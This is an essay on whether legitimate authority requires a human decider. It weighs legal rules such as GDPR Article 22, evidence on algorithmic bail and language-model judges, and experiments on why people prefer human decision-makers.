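# Does Legitimate Authority Require a Human Decision-Maker?

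## What it means to say that authority requires a human

The human requirement is the claim that some exercises of authority are legitimate only if a human makes the decision. It is debated in political philosophy and legal theory, and versions of it now appear in legislation on several continents. Its defenders hold that a judge, a benefits officer or anyone else with authority over people must be human, however accurate a machine might be. Their opponents answer that people can demand only a good decision, and that who or what makes it does not matter in itself. The dispute matters in practice because public bodies already use software when they assess welfare claims, hire staff or set bail.

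Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that gathered its data by crawling the web. The check had flagged her by mistake, which came to light only because one person took the trouble to investigate. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) repeats this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil as perhaps the most powerful expression of public worry about decisions made by machines.

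But the story mixes two complaints, since the answer Taylor got was both automated and false. To separate them, we can suppose that the program makes no more mistakes than housing officials do, and that it correctly finds that Taylor does not qualify. An official would have refused her too, perhaps after a longer wait. Does she still have something to complain about? If not, the problem in the real case was the error, and a better program would fix it. If she does, a human official would have provided something that an accurate program does not, and a defender of the human requirement has to say what it is.

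### Authority, legitimacy and acceptance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, gives people reasons to believe something, while a practical authority issues directives that give them reasons to act. A machine that forecasts well can become a theoretical authority by being right often enough, but that doesn't give it practical authority, just as a meteorologist who knows that it will rain has no right to cancel a wedding.

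The human requirement concerns practical authority, which is a justified right to decide for others and bind them, and not just the power to do so, which a kidnapper also has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several parts of this right, including a liberty to issue and enforce directives and the ability to put people under a duty by issuing them. A full right to rule includes both, along with a claim that subjects respect it. One part can exist without the others, and this may well happen with machines. For example, a city might be justified in collecting the fines that a speed camera generates even if no driver has a duty to obey the camera. The full right is contentious because it requires so much of the people subject to it. On Joseph Raz's influential account, a valid directive displaces some of the reasons that its subject would otherwise have weighed, so obeying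 means giving up part of one's own judgement.

Acceptance is people's belief that an authority is legitimate, and it does not by itself make the authority legitimate. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, use "legitimate" for any authority that people generally accept, which causes confusion in debates about AI. Suppose a man arrives in a remote district with a forged commission and sets himself up as magistrate. Everyone obeys him, and nobody notices that he sells his verdicts. He has acceptance but no right to bind anybody. A properly appointed and scrupulous magistrate then replaces him and rules against the district's largest employer. The whole town comes to loathe her, but her rulings still bind it.

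Whether people accept a machine's decisions is also a separate question from whether it is right to rely on them. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after residents pressed for the change, and that the human decision-makers who replaced it found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The episode is good evidence that the tool lacked acceptance, but a poll could not settle whether the city had been wrong to rely on it. Similarly, if the public came to trust machine judges completely, a poll showing that trust would not establish that it was right to rely on them.

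Some philosophers, including A. John Simmons, hold that nobody may impose duties on another person without that person's consent. They treat consent as an act by which someone waives a right, so a population that has merely got used to automated decisions has not consented.

### Two kinds of value in a procedure

A procedure has instrumental value when it produces good results and non-instrumental value when something about it is worth having apart from them. Trial by jury might have both. Twelve people may catch errors that one judge would miss, and being judged by one's fellow citizens may be valuable even where a lone judge would reach the same verdicts. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) attributes both kinds of value to the legal practice of giving reasons, which helps to produce better and more just decisions and also respects the autonomy of the person they concern.

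The distinction determines what evidence could count against requiring a human. An instrumental defence of human deciders depends on their deciding better than machines, which can't be assumed. People rely on rough mental shortcuts that lead to biased outcomes, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that they can be inconsistent, unreliable and sometimes opaque. If machines come to decide better, an instrumental defence fails. A non-instrumental defence survives, but it has more to explain, because it must name a good that Taylor loses even when the answer is correct and prompt.

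Lawmakers seldom say which defence they have in mind. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* lists the considerations they have offered: fear of arbitrary power and of discrimination, the lack of accountability and democratic legitimacy, people's inability to take part in the decision, and an affront to human dignity when a system without empathy judges a person's "data shadow". Discrimination is largely a matter of results, so a better system might cure it, but a lower error rate could not restore dignity, if the dignity argument works at all. Several of the other considerations could be understood either way. People might want to take part in a decision because they know facts that the file omits, or because being excluded from a proceeding about their own life is an insult whatever the outcome.

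### Versions of the requirement

Nobody applies the human requirement to traffic lights. Its defenders disagree about how much weight it has, which decisions it covers, and at what stage a human must be involved, so an objection that defeats one version may not affect another.

The absolute version of the requirement admits no exceptions. For example, *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from China's Supreme People's Court, bars AI from making a judicial decision in place of the judge "in any case", however far the technology advances. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that the court's president, Zhang Jun, restated this position to the national legislature in March 2026, affirming that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Evidence about accuracy cannot refute such a rule, so its supporters must stand by it even where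 the human court convicts more innocent people than AI would.

A weighed version treats the absence of a human as a real loss that a large enough gain could outweigh. If officials wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 eligible claimants and a machine wrongly refuses 20, someone who holds this version must say whether a human decision for everybody is worth 80 extra wrongful refusals, and at what number the answer would change, though few advocates name one.

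Whether a decision requires a human most often depends on the stakes. Canada's federal government sorts automated systems into four impact levels under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. At the lower two, where effects are likely to be reversible and short-lived, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, where effects are hard to reverse or permanent, a human must make the final decision. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, calls this pattern a puzzle because legislators insist on a human more firmly as the stakes rise, despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. If accuracy were the only concern, legislators would have reason to rely more on machines as the stakes rose, wherever machines had the better record. The Canadian pattern makes sense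 if machines are less reliable in the gravest cases, or if what a human adds apart from accuracy matters more when the stakes are higher.

Another approach is to require a human only for decisions that go against someone. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Similarly, a California law signed in September 2026 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). A further approach reserves particular kinds of judgement for humans, above all punishment and decisions that leave the official wide discretion. Huq finds no sound basis for a general right to a human decision, but still wants machines kept away from choices that call for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgement.

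Versions of the requirement also differ on the stage at which a human must decide. A strict version requires a human at first instance for every claimant, while a looser one lets the machine decide first and brings in a human on appeal. The European ethical charter on AI in judicial systems is looser on this point, since it requires a competent court to hear the case if someone requests review, as *Human Review of Automated Decision* notes. Relying on appeals is cheaper and directs human attention to the disputed cases. But it also depends on the claimant to notice that something is wrong and act on it, and Taylor's error surfaced only because somebody else looked.

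The stage at which humans are involved also matters because no decision is purely a machine's. People choose the data, pick the outcome that the system predicts and set the score at which an application fails. Huq concludes that claims to a human decision depend on when humans are involved rather than on whether they are. Requiring a human therefore makes a difference only if it means that a human must decide the individual case while looking at the applicant's file.

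### Three legal forms

*The right to human decision*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, sorts the legal proposals into three forms. A right to contest lets a person take a machine's decision to a human reviewer. A right to opt out lets the person refuse machine decision and have a human decide instead. Exclusion bars machines from a class of decisions, whatever the person affected would prefer. Shany makes the same division into a right of appeal, an opt-out and a ban.

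Only exclusion fully enacts the human requirement. Under the other two forms, a machine's decision stands unless someone objects. This fits a weaker principle, that a machine may bind people who could have had a human decide but did not ask for one. The forms also differ over whose interest the human protects. An opt-out treats the human decision as the claimant's own, to insist on or give up. Exclusion makes sense if the public has a stake in who judges, or if no one can validly give up a human decision.

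A French law of 1978 banned sole reliance on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct, and a version of that ban passed into European data protection law. Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", but it leaves open how much a human must do. Huq and Shany both read the article as an opt-out. It has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that other legislation authorises. In the first two cases the person may still obtain human intervention and contest the result, so the regulation combines two of the forms. A separate EU directive for police and criminal justice bodies instead requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects, unless a law authorises them and guarantees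 at least a right to human intervention.

China's courts exclude machines from judging. Outside the courts, Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) lets a person demand clarification of an automated decision with significant impact and refuse to have it made by automated means alone. The African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data, in force since 2023, protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates them personally. The federal text in the United States is weaker, since the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights endorsed an opt-out in favour of human alternatives but has no legal force. Wisconsin's Supreme Court went further for the state's courts in 2016, when it held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in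 deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community.

*The right to human decision* adds the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay to the list and estimates that the governments and bodies endorsing some form of the right have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. This agreement is strikingly broad, but it is only on a phrase. Shany thinks the right is becoming a human right but concedes that its contents are still changing, including which decisions it covers and how much a human must do.

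### Three kinds of machine

The legal texts mostly use one term for very different systems. Canada's directive covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", from rules-based systems to neural networks. Wang (2026) points out in *China* that China's personal information law regulates "automated decision-making" without defining it. The philosophical arguments require us to distinguish at least three kinds of decision-maker.

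A fixed-rule system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. It might check whether a household's income falls below a limit and whether the applicant lives in the county, and grant the claim if both hold. A statistical system learns patterns from past cases that link features of applicants or defendants to some outcome, such as missing a court date. It uses these patterns to give each new person a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A language model can read the whole file, including the applicant's own letter, and write a decision in prose with reasons. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, distinguishes the last two as task-specific machine learning and generative AI, whose underlying models can perform a wide range of tasks.

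The complaint that machines are inscrutable applies to complex statistical systems and language models, whose makers often cannot trace why a given output appeared. It does not apply to a fixed rule that anyone can look up, or to some simpler statistical systems. *AllotNet*, for example, has weights that a reviewer can read directly, so a person can ask why a case ranked where it did. The complaint that machines judge people by what others like them have done describes a statistical score exactly. A fixed rule also ignores much that is particular to a person, but so does any statute with an income limit, and the legislators who set the limit can answer for it.

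Language models pose the biggest challenge to the older arguments. Huq's 2020 account of where machine decisions are feasible focused on machine learning as a tool for prediction. It covered high-volume decisions with plenty of historical data, such as those on welfare, hiring and bail, and left out many matters that courts resolve at trial. A language model can produce a ruling on an unusual contract or a contested custody case without data on comparable past outcomes. It can also produce written reasons addressed to the person who lost, which a score alone does not provide. Critics who objected that machine judges issue numbers without explanation now have to show what is wrong with those written reasons.

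## The argument for whichever decider makes the better decisions

Human officials can be biased, inscrutable and contemptuous of the people in front of them. Opponents of the human requirement start from this fact, because critics charge machines with the same faults. If both deciders have a fault, it can't by itself be a reason to insist on one of them. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, names this line of reasoning the better decision argument. It runs roughly as follows:

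1. An objection to machine deciders appeals to some value, such as accuracy, fairness or respect.
2. Humans fall short of that value too, and how often each decider falls short is a matter of fact.
3. Anyone who cares about the value should want whichever decider does better by it.
4. So the objection supports a claim to the better decision, and it supports a human decision only where humans do better.

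Suppose a computer program that decides benefit claims turns down too many applicants from one neighbourhood. Someone who objects to this wants those applicants treated fairly. Repairing the program might achieve that, but sending their files back to officials who turn down even more of them would not. The objection is therefore about a technical problem rather than a moral limit on machines.

The first step deserves the most scrutiny because it assumes that we can describe each value without mentioning a human. We can describe fairness that way, but not the value of being judged by someone who could one day be put on trial herself, which no improvement in software would supply. A defender of the human requirement therefore has to find a value that can't be described without mentioning a human, and then show that it is worth something.

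In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese restates the argument as a comparison between two sorts of algorithm, digital ones and the human routines that now produce official judgments. If the digital ones work better in the ways that matter, Coglianese sees at least a prima facie case against any right to the worse procedure. Coglianese also thinks people may eventually call for a right to a machine decision, though this would show only that they accept such decisions. On eBay, customers who have used the fully automated dispute tool are more inclined to come back than customers who never had a dispute. Someone who has waited years for an administrative hearing might also prefer a machine's answer today.

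### Huq's search for a justification

Much of the support for this argument comes from *A Right to a Human Decision*, in which Huq sorts the possible justifications for such a right into four groups and rejects each as a general basis for it.

One family of arguments appeals to accuracy. American courts treat accuracy as a property of a whole system of adjudication and tolerate some mistakes, since even proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some wrongful convictions. A right to accuracy in this sense favours whichever system makes fewer mistakes, and Huq thinks this will often be the machine for tasks that both humans and machines can perform. Unequal errors are a harder problem, because no bail tool can equalise all the common measures of false positives across social groups at once. But human judges can distribute their errors just as unevenly, and Huq expects them to make more errors overall.

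A larger group of arguments concerns the person judged. Being heard may matter even when it doesn't change the outcome, but Huq doubts that its value depends on having a human listener. A claimant may find it humiliating to appear before a stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her, and an impersonal program could spare her that. Huq also argues that a hope for mercy can't support a right to a human decision, since nobody has a right to mercy. Another argument is that a state earns its moral claim on citizens' allegiance by letting them take part in decisions about them. Huq doesn't find this compelling but admits to lacking a complete answer to it. That is a serious gap, because the argument bears directly on what makes authority legitimate.

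Taking part can also change the result, because an applicant like Catherine Taylor may know something that the file omits. Huq replies that human review introduces new mistakes as well as correcting old ones. People whom the program correctly refused will appeal too (Huq calls them Elizabeth Taylors), and a reviewer can't easily tell them from the Catherines. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate by overriding a statistical risk score. He thinks the pertinent question in Catherine Taylor's case is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it got her case wrong. A policymaker can accept this more easily than an applicant whom the program wrongly turned down.

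Other arguments concern how the state acts, whatever the outcome. One is that the state may owe people reasons for its decisions. But much official action comes without reasons, including the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case. A machine's designers also have reasons for the data and the target they choose, so Huq thinks the reasons exist but are formed earlier, before the machine decides.

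Perhaps the state should also judge people on their own conduct rather than on statistics about others. Huq tests this idea with the example of a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner is out and infers that the screen is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen was not in fact blue, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's mistake would need an explanation, such as poor eyesight. Only the friend's evidence depends on the screen's actual color at the time. Huq grants that this difference matters when the state holds someone responsible for a past act, because punishment based on statistics alone gives people no incentive to behave. The difference matters much less for predictions, which make up most official uses of machine learning, and human officials rely on statistics too.

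The last group of arguments concerns society as a whole. Human deciders slow the state down, keep the law open to revision and may stop power from concentrating in the hands of whoever holds the data. Huq sympathises but doubts that individuals separately exercising a personal right could achieve much of this. Regular audits would guard more directly against careless reliance on machines, and breaking up concentrations of power would address the imbalance more directly.

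Huq tentatively suggests that people should instead have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. Lawyers would have to work out what due process, privacy and equality add. The proposal covers only tasks that suit machines, and Huq meant the exception for morally charged choices to hold "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine". Cox points out that this exception rested partly on what software could not then do. Language models now write passable moral argument, so the case for the better decider may extend to morally charged choices too.

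### Letting experts judge the output

Lawyers disagree about how to decide cases with an ethical component, so it is hard to tell whether a language model's decision in one is better. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railroad worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do, even if the best of the judges it would replace do better.

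Volokh makes persuasion the standard because contested legal questions have no agreed answers to check an opinion against. An evaluator can still say whether an opinion has convinced her, and if it has, she believes its result is correct. Volokh thinks it would make little sense to keep agreeing with a judge's rulings and still call the judge bad. On his view, how a program reaches its rulings is irrelevant. A program that generated millions of drafts and screened them against precedent would be the better judge if its opinions persuaded the panel more often than those of a rival built to follow legal rules. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, calls this attitude "outcome-thinking" in *How to Think About AI* (2025) and contrasts it with "process-thinking", which focuses on how the work gets done. For findings of fact, Volokh wants a different test, using cases in which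 the organisers already know who is lying.

Persuasiveness becomes a less reliable test as the writer gets better. Volokh's program drafts the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible outcome and picks the one that scores highest. A good enough writer could persuade the panel of either outcome, and its success would then show only how well it writes. Volokh replies that retired judges have decades of practice in resisting trained persuaders. But those persuaders were human lawyers, and each faced an opponent in court who pointed out what they had left out.

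Machine judges may also be too easy to persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that put 20 model set-ups in the judge's role to measure how much argument sways them. If the more skilful advocate can sway the program regardless of the merits, the litigant with more money for advocacy has an advantage, much as in a human court.

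Even Volokh doesn't think that passing the test would make a program a judge. He thinks that adopting AI judges in the United States would and should require constitutional authorisation, supported by more than a bare majority. So on his view, better opinions give the public a reason to grant a machine authority, but the machine has no authority until the public grants it.

### Bias and noise

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Cox cites in support of machine decision-makers, argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms can eliminate noise, meaning unwanted variability in judgments. Noise differs from bias, which is error in a consistent direction, as when all of a court's judges jail too many people. A court is noisy if it would jail or free the same defendant depending on which judge is sitting that day.

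*Noise* (2021), which Sunstein wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, divides noise into three kinds. Level noise is the difference in judges' average severity, as when one jails 20% of defendants and another jails 40%. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges respond to particular cases, even when they are equally severe on average. One may be harder on drug offences, for example, and another on domestic violence. Occasion noise is variation within a single judge, who might decide the same case differently after a bad night's sleep.

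Huq reports a large instance of level noise. In 2005 the US Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a very simple algorithm, as binding. Sentences then varied much more from judge to judge, and the economist Crystal Yang found that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could be sentenced to six more months.

A conventional scoring program has none of this noise, since it gives the same file the same score every time. But it can still be biased, and it will then repeat its mistake in every courtroom that uses it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can get different answers on different runs, which reintroduces occasion noise. In the persuadability experiment, the name a model gave as its answer occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning before it.

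### The evidence on accuracy

Bail is a natural place to compare humans and machines, because much of the decision is a forecast of what a defendant will do if released. Huq relies on *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on several years of New York City cases. The comparison is difficult because the court finds out whether a defendant comes back only if the judge releases her. When the program would have released someone the judge jailed, there is no outcome to check either decision against, and the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

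Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which let Kleinberg and colleagues get around part of this problem. Lenient judges release more people, so more of their cases have known outcomes. The researchers let the program pick which of those released defendants to jail until it matched the jailing rate of stricter judges, then compared the results. In one simulation, the program could cut pretrial crime (which here includes missing a court date) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Huq also cites a study of domestic violence arraignments, in which Berk and colleagues estimated that machine forecasts could halve the share of released defendants who offended again, from 20% to 10%.

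Some widely used tools have a much weaker record. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that draws on more than 130 variables, has informed decisions about over a million US defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated an earlier experiment in which laypeople had predicted as well as algorithms, and found the same result. But algorithms predicted better than people in the three other datasets it examined. The gap was especially wide when participants did not get immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, and judges seldom get such feedback either.

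Imagine a city with 10,000 bail cases a year. If its courts released everyone, 2,000 defendants would flee or commit a crime and 8,000 would do neither. The judges jail 3,000 people, of whom 1,000 would have fled or committed a crime and 2,000 would not. A more accurate program also jails 3,000, but 1,400 of them would have fled or committed a crime and 1,600 would not, so it jails 400 fewer people who would have done neither.

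Insisting on human judges therefore puts 400 more harmless people in jail every year and leaves 400 more defendants free to flee or commit crimes. These are net figures, because the program would also jail some harmless people whom a judge would have freed. Anyone who values a human decision for its own sake has to say that it is worth these harms.

A compromise would let the program decide and have a judge review everyone it jails, but this improves accuracy only if the judge can pick out the program's mistakes. Suppose she frees 500 of the 3,000, and half of those she frees are harmless. The city then has 250 fewer needless jailings and 250 more defendants who flee or offend, so the total number of mistakes hasn't changed. She would have done slightly better by choosing 500 at random, because more than half of the 3,000 were harmless.

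But forecasting is a small part of what judges do. To test how well language models apply law to facts, researchers have given them the materials from earlier experiments on human judges, which were designed to have a legally correct outcome. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided, and found that precedent strongly affected its rulings. A later version of the study, *Judge AI* (2026), concludes that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges did.

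Not every model does so well. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 followed the law in only 50% of their decisions, worse than the judges. Neither is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem before it answers, and both are far behind the systems of late 2026. Their failure shows the need to choose a model carefully more than it shows what machines can do.

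It is less clear that following the law more accurately makes for better judging. *Judge AI* notes that the model was about as strict as a group of students, whom most people would not consider qualified to be judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the contrast as one between formalists, who apply legal rules strictly, and realists, who also consider things such as fairness. If the judges departed from precedent because they rightly thought that following it would be unjust, the model's higher score counts against the model.

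### What counts as better

The bail example conceals the same difficulty. Suppose the city could also run its program on a lenient setting that jails only 1,500 people, or could abolish pretrial jail altogether:

| Policy | Harmless people jailed | Released defendants who flee or offend | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Program, strict setting | 1,600 | 600 | 2,200 |
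| Program, lenient setting | 600 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Releasing everyone produces fewer mistakes than the strict program does, but every mistake is a defendant who flees or commits a crime. Which policy is best depends on how many needless jailings are as bad as one flight or crime, and data on defendants cannot answer that. *Judging facts, judging norms* observes that courts already use factual predictions of reoffending to make normative judgments about bail and sentencing, as if the judgments followed directly from the predictions.

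Cox thinks that the better decision argument wrongly assumes we know what "better" means. (Cox does not side with human judges either, and argues that they often cannot give the explanations people demand of machines.) Cox uses "normative uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain even when all the facts are known. It differs from disagreement, because a judge sitting alone can have it. It also differs from the problem of getting a machine to do what we want, which Cox illustrates with a children's programme in which the children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the trash. The children knew what they wanted but gave a bad instruction, whereas someone with normative uncertainty doesn't know what to want.

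Cox thinks it is irrational to build in only the most plausible objective, as an engineer might propose on the grounds that we have to decide somehow. In one of Cox's two cases, a judge slightly favours a theory of judging that lets either side win over a rival theory that requires a ruling for the plaintiff. Both theories allow a ruling for the plaintiff, but a program with only the favoured theory built in might rule for the defendant, and so run a large risk of error for no gain.

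In the other case, the judge is 90% confident in a theory on which the defendant should win but ruling for the plaintiff would be only a minor mistake. She has 10% confidence in a theory on which the plaintiff should win and ruling for the defendant would be a disaster. Suppose the minor mistake does 1 unit of harm and the disaster does D units. Ruling for the plaintiff then has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and ruling for the defendant has an expected harm of 0.1 × D. If D is greater than 9, she should rule for the plaintiff, even though she is 90% sure of a theory that favours the defendant. The program will rule for the defendant however large D is. This calculation works only if both theories measure mistakes on the same scale, and Cox concedes that they often don't and that nobody has solved this problem.

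Cox uses these cases to revive the complaint that machines don't treat people as individuals. A litigant may have a feature that matters only on the rival theory, and that feature may raise the stakes enough to change the right ruling for her. A judge can respond to it, but a program that encodes the favoured theory cannot. Cox would therefore ask how much we should settle in advance instead of whether humans or machines are better, and compares the choice to one between a set menu and à la carte. A self-driving car needs its rules before a child runs into the road. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases as they come, so Cox suspects that they should settle less beforehand.

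The reply is good, but it helps the human requirement less than it might seem to. In the table, the strict program makes fewer mistakes of both sorts than the judges, so it beats them however we weigh a needless jailing against a crime. Uncertainty about the weights does matter when we compare the judges with the lenient setting, which spares 1,400 harmless people and lets 100 more defendants flee or offend. Legislatures also "just pick". When a statute sets an income limit for housing assistance, the official who applies it has no more freedom than a program to consult a rival theory. Cox's objection is to settling things by fixed rule, and it applies whether a person or a machine follows the rule.

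The objection is weaker still against systems that can weigh several moral views. Cox describes work by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig on machines that treat human objectives as unknown, act cautiously and ask questions. Cox allows that such machines might suit even courts, provided they work in conversation with people. A language model can already set out what several moral theories recommend in a custody case and how serious a mistake would be under each, and its operators can have it refer the case to a person when the theories conflict. It may do this badly, but as Cox acknowledges, human judges don't carry out the calculation either.

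If the weights emerge from training, nobody chose them, and if a ministry sets them, it has still "just picked", but at a higher level. A single model's weights could also govern every case in a country. Thousands of judges with different theories don't all make the same moral mistake at once, so some of what Sunstein counts as noise may limit the harm from any one mistake, though defendants who draw the wrong judge still suffer it.

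A supporter of the better decision argument can accept all of this. A decider that handles moral uncertainty well is to that extent a better decider, and Cox's reasoning doesn't require it to be human.

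## Whether the preference for human deciders is a bias

Many people want a human to decide even when they are told that a machine would do equally well. Defenders of the human requirement can take this as a sign that a human decision has a value apart from its accuracy. Their opponents can try to explain it away with what philosophers call a debunking argument, which attacks a belief by pointing to its causes:

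1. People prefer human deciders because humans are familiar, because algorithms put them off, or because they forgive a human's errors more readily than a machine's.
2. These causes would produce the preference whether or not a human decision had any special value.
3. So the preference is no evidence of such a value, and it deserves no weight.

Someone who grew up with mercury thermometers may distrust a digital one, but that distrust isn't evidence about which thermometer is right. If people prefer human judges because they are used to them, the same is true of that preference.

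Even a sound debunking argument wouldn't refute the human requirement, because a defender might have grounds for it that don't depend on what people prefer. The argument's conclusion also combines two claims, that the preference is poor evidence and that it deserves no weight. The first doesn't imply the second, since a patient's refusal of treatment deserves some weight even when the reasons for it are bad. Whether the argument reaches that conclusion depends on why people prefer human deciders, which several large experiments have now studied.

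### The fairness gap

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had 1,710 US adults read about a man who loses a legal decision. Depending on the version, he is denied a refund for a camera, is denied bail, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The versions also differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow or impossible to describe simply. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and their ratings averaged 0.466 points lower when an algorithm decided. This gap did not differ significantly between the three cases, although sentencing calls for moral judgement and the dispute over the camera does not.

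A second experiment used only the bail case, with 5,086 adults. The gap was 0.578 points. A hearing raised ratings by 0.287 and intelligible reasoning raised them by 0.295, so the two together raised ratings about as much as a human decider did. Participants rated an algorithm that offered both as no less fair than a human who offered neither.

People thought the human was fairer than the algorithm both when neither held a hearing and when both did. The gap was about 0.52 points without hearings and about 0.65 with them, and the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. People also valued a hearing before either decider, so comparing an algorithm that holds a hearing with a human who does not cannot show that they only wanted a hearing.

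In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters rejecting a refugee's request to move, a mother's application for daycare and a student's application for a master's course. The letters either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons or only general ones, participants rated the automated decisions more than 0.47 points lower on a 7-point scale. When the letters gave reasons specific to the applicant, the gap fell to about 0.2 and was no longer statistically significant in the refugee and university cases. The human and automated letters gave identical reasons, so the comparison is fair. Perhaps people assume that an official who signs a letter has looked at the file, but want evidence that a machine has. If so, they preferred the human largely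 because they wanted attention to the case.

### Beliefs about performance

Chen and colleagues told participants that the decider was highly accurate, whether it was a human or an algorithm. Participants still thought the algorithm was less accurate, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for 29.3% of the gap in the bail experiment. The belief that the algorithm was less thorough accounts for another 27.3%. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective account for 12%, and doubts about whether he could voice his arguments account for only 2%. These estimates are rough, because some people may call robot judges inaccurate simply because they dislike them. But the estimates suggest that many people prefer human judges because they expect them to judge better.

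Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, found more direct evidence of this. About 9,000 Americans chose between pairs of deciders, for either bail or bank loans, after seeing each one's error rates. Some pairs consisted of a human and an algorithm, whose error rates were the same on average. People chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for bail and 4.3 for loans. But in the bail case, about a third of participants believed that algorithms are both fairer and more effective in real life, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Another 40% believed the same of humans and chose the human 63% of the time.

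For many people, then, the preference for human deciders responds to how well each decider performs, which matters morally. If they are wrong about the facts, the remedy is to show them better evidence. This would probably work, since an algorithm whose decisions led to a crime rate 8 points lower than the human's would have had an even chance of being chosen.

People sometimes prefer algorithms, which also counts against a general aversion to them. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), participants earned money from a series of tasks, then chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the earnings between two people. According to the University of Portsmouth, the sample was over 200 people from the UK and Germany. More than 60% of them chose the algorithm, and worries about a biased human did not explain why. Yet participants viewed the decisions made by humans more favourably, so people's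 preference about who should decide can differ from their judgement of the decisions.

Preferences also differ between groups. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, describes a 2024 US study in which Kim and Peng found a general aversion to AI judges, but more approval of them among racial and ethnic minorities than among the majority. People who expect worse treatment from human judges might well be more open to AI judges, though the finding doesn't establish the cause.

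There is less evidence on whether unfamiliarity explains the preference. If people preferred human deciders only because machines are new to them, the preference should fade with experience and reflection. *On Human Factors in Machine Fairness*, a dissertation that includes deliberation experiments in the UK, found roughly the reverse for AI in general. Favourable information quickly raised approval, but deeper deliberation eroded it just as quickly, while opposition remained stable.

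### Judging humans by intention and machines by outcome

A double standard for errors looks more like a bias. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, César Hidalgo describes dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged the same act performed by either a human or a machine, such as accidentally digging up a grave with an excavator. They forgave machines less readily for accidents, especially when someone got hurt. Hidalgo's team built a statistical model that predicted how wrong an act seemed from how harmful and how intentional it seemed. Judgments of machines depended almost entirely on harm, but in judgments of humans the two factors multiplied each other, so harm seemed far worse when the person appeared to intend it.

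Hidalgo concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, which is different from simply favouring humans. Judging humans by intention should make people harsher towards a human who does harm on purpose than towards a machine that causes the same harm. Bansak and Paulson cite consistent research, which found that discrimination by algorithms provoked less moral outrage than discrimination by humans.

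The habit is defensible as a way of assigning blame. A driver who hits a child by accident has an excuse that a driver who aimed at the child lacks, and an excavator probably has no intentions that could excuse it. But it would be a mistake to choose a decider in the same way. If a judge wrongly jails a defendant, her good intentions may make her less blameworthy, but they don't make the jailing any less harmful to the defendant than if a program had ordered it.

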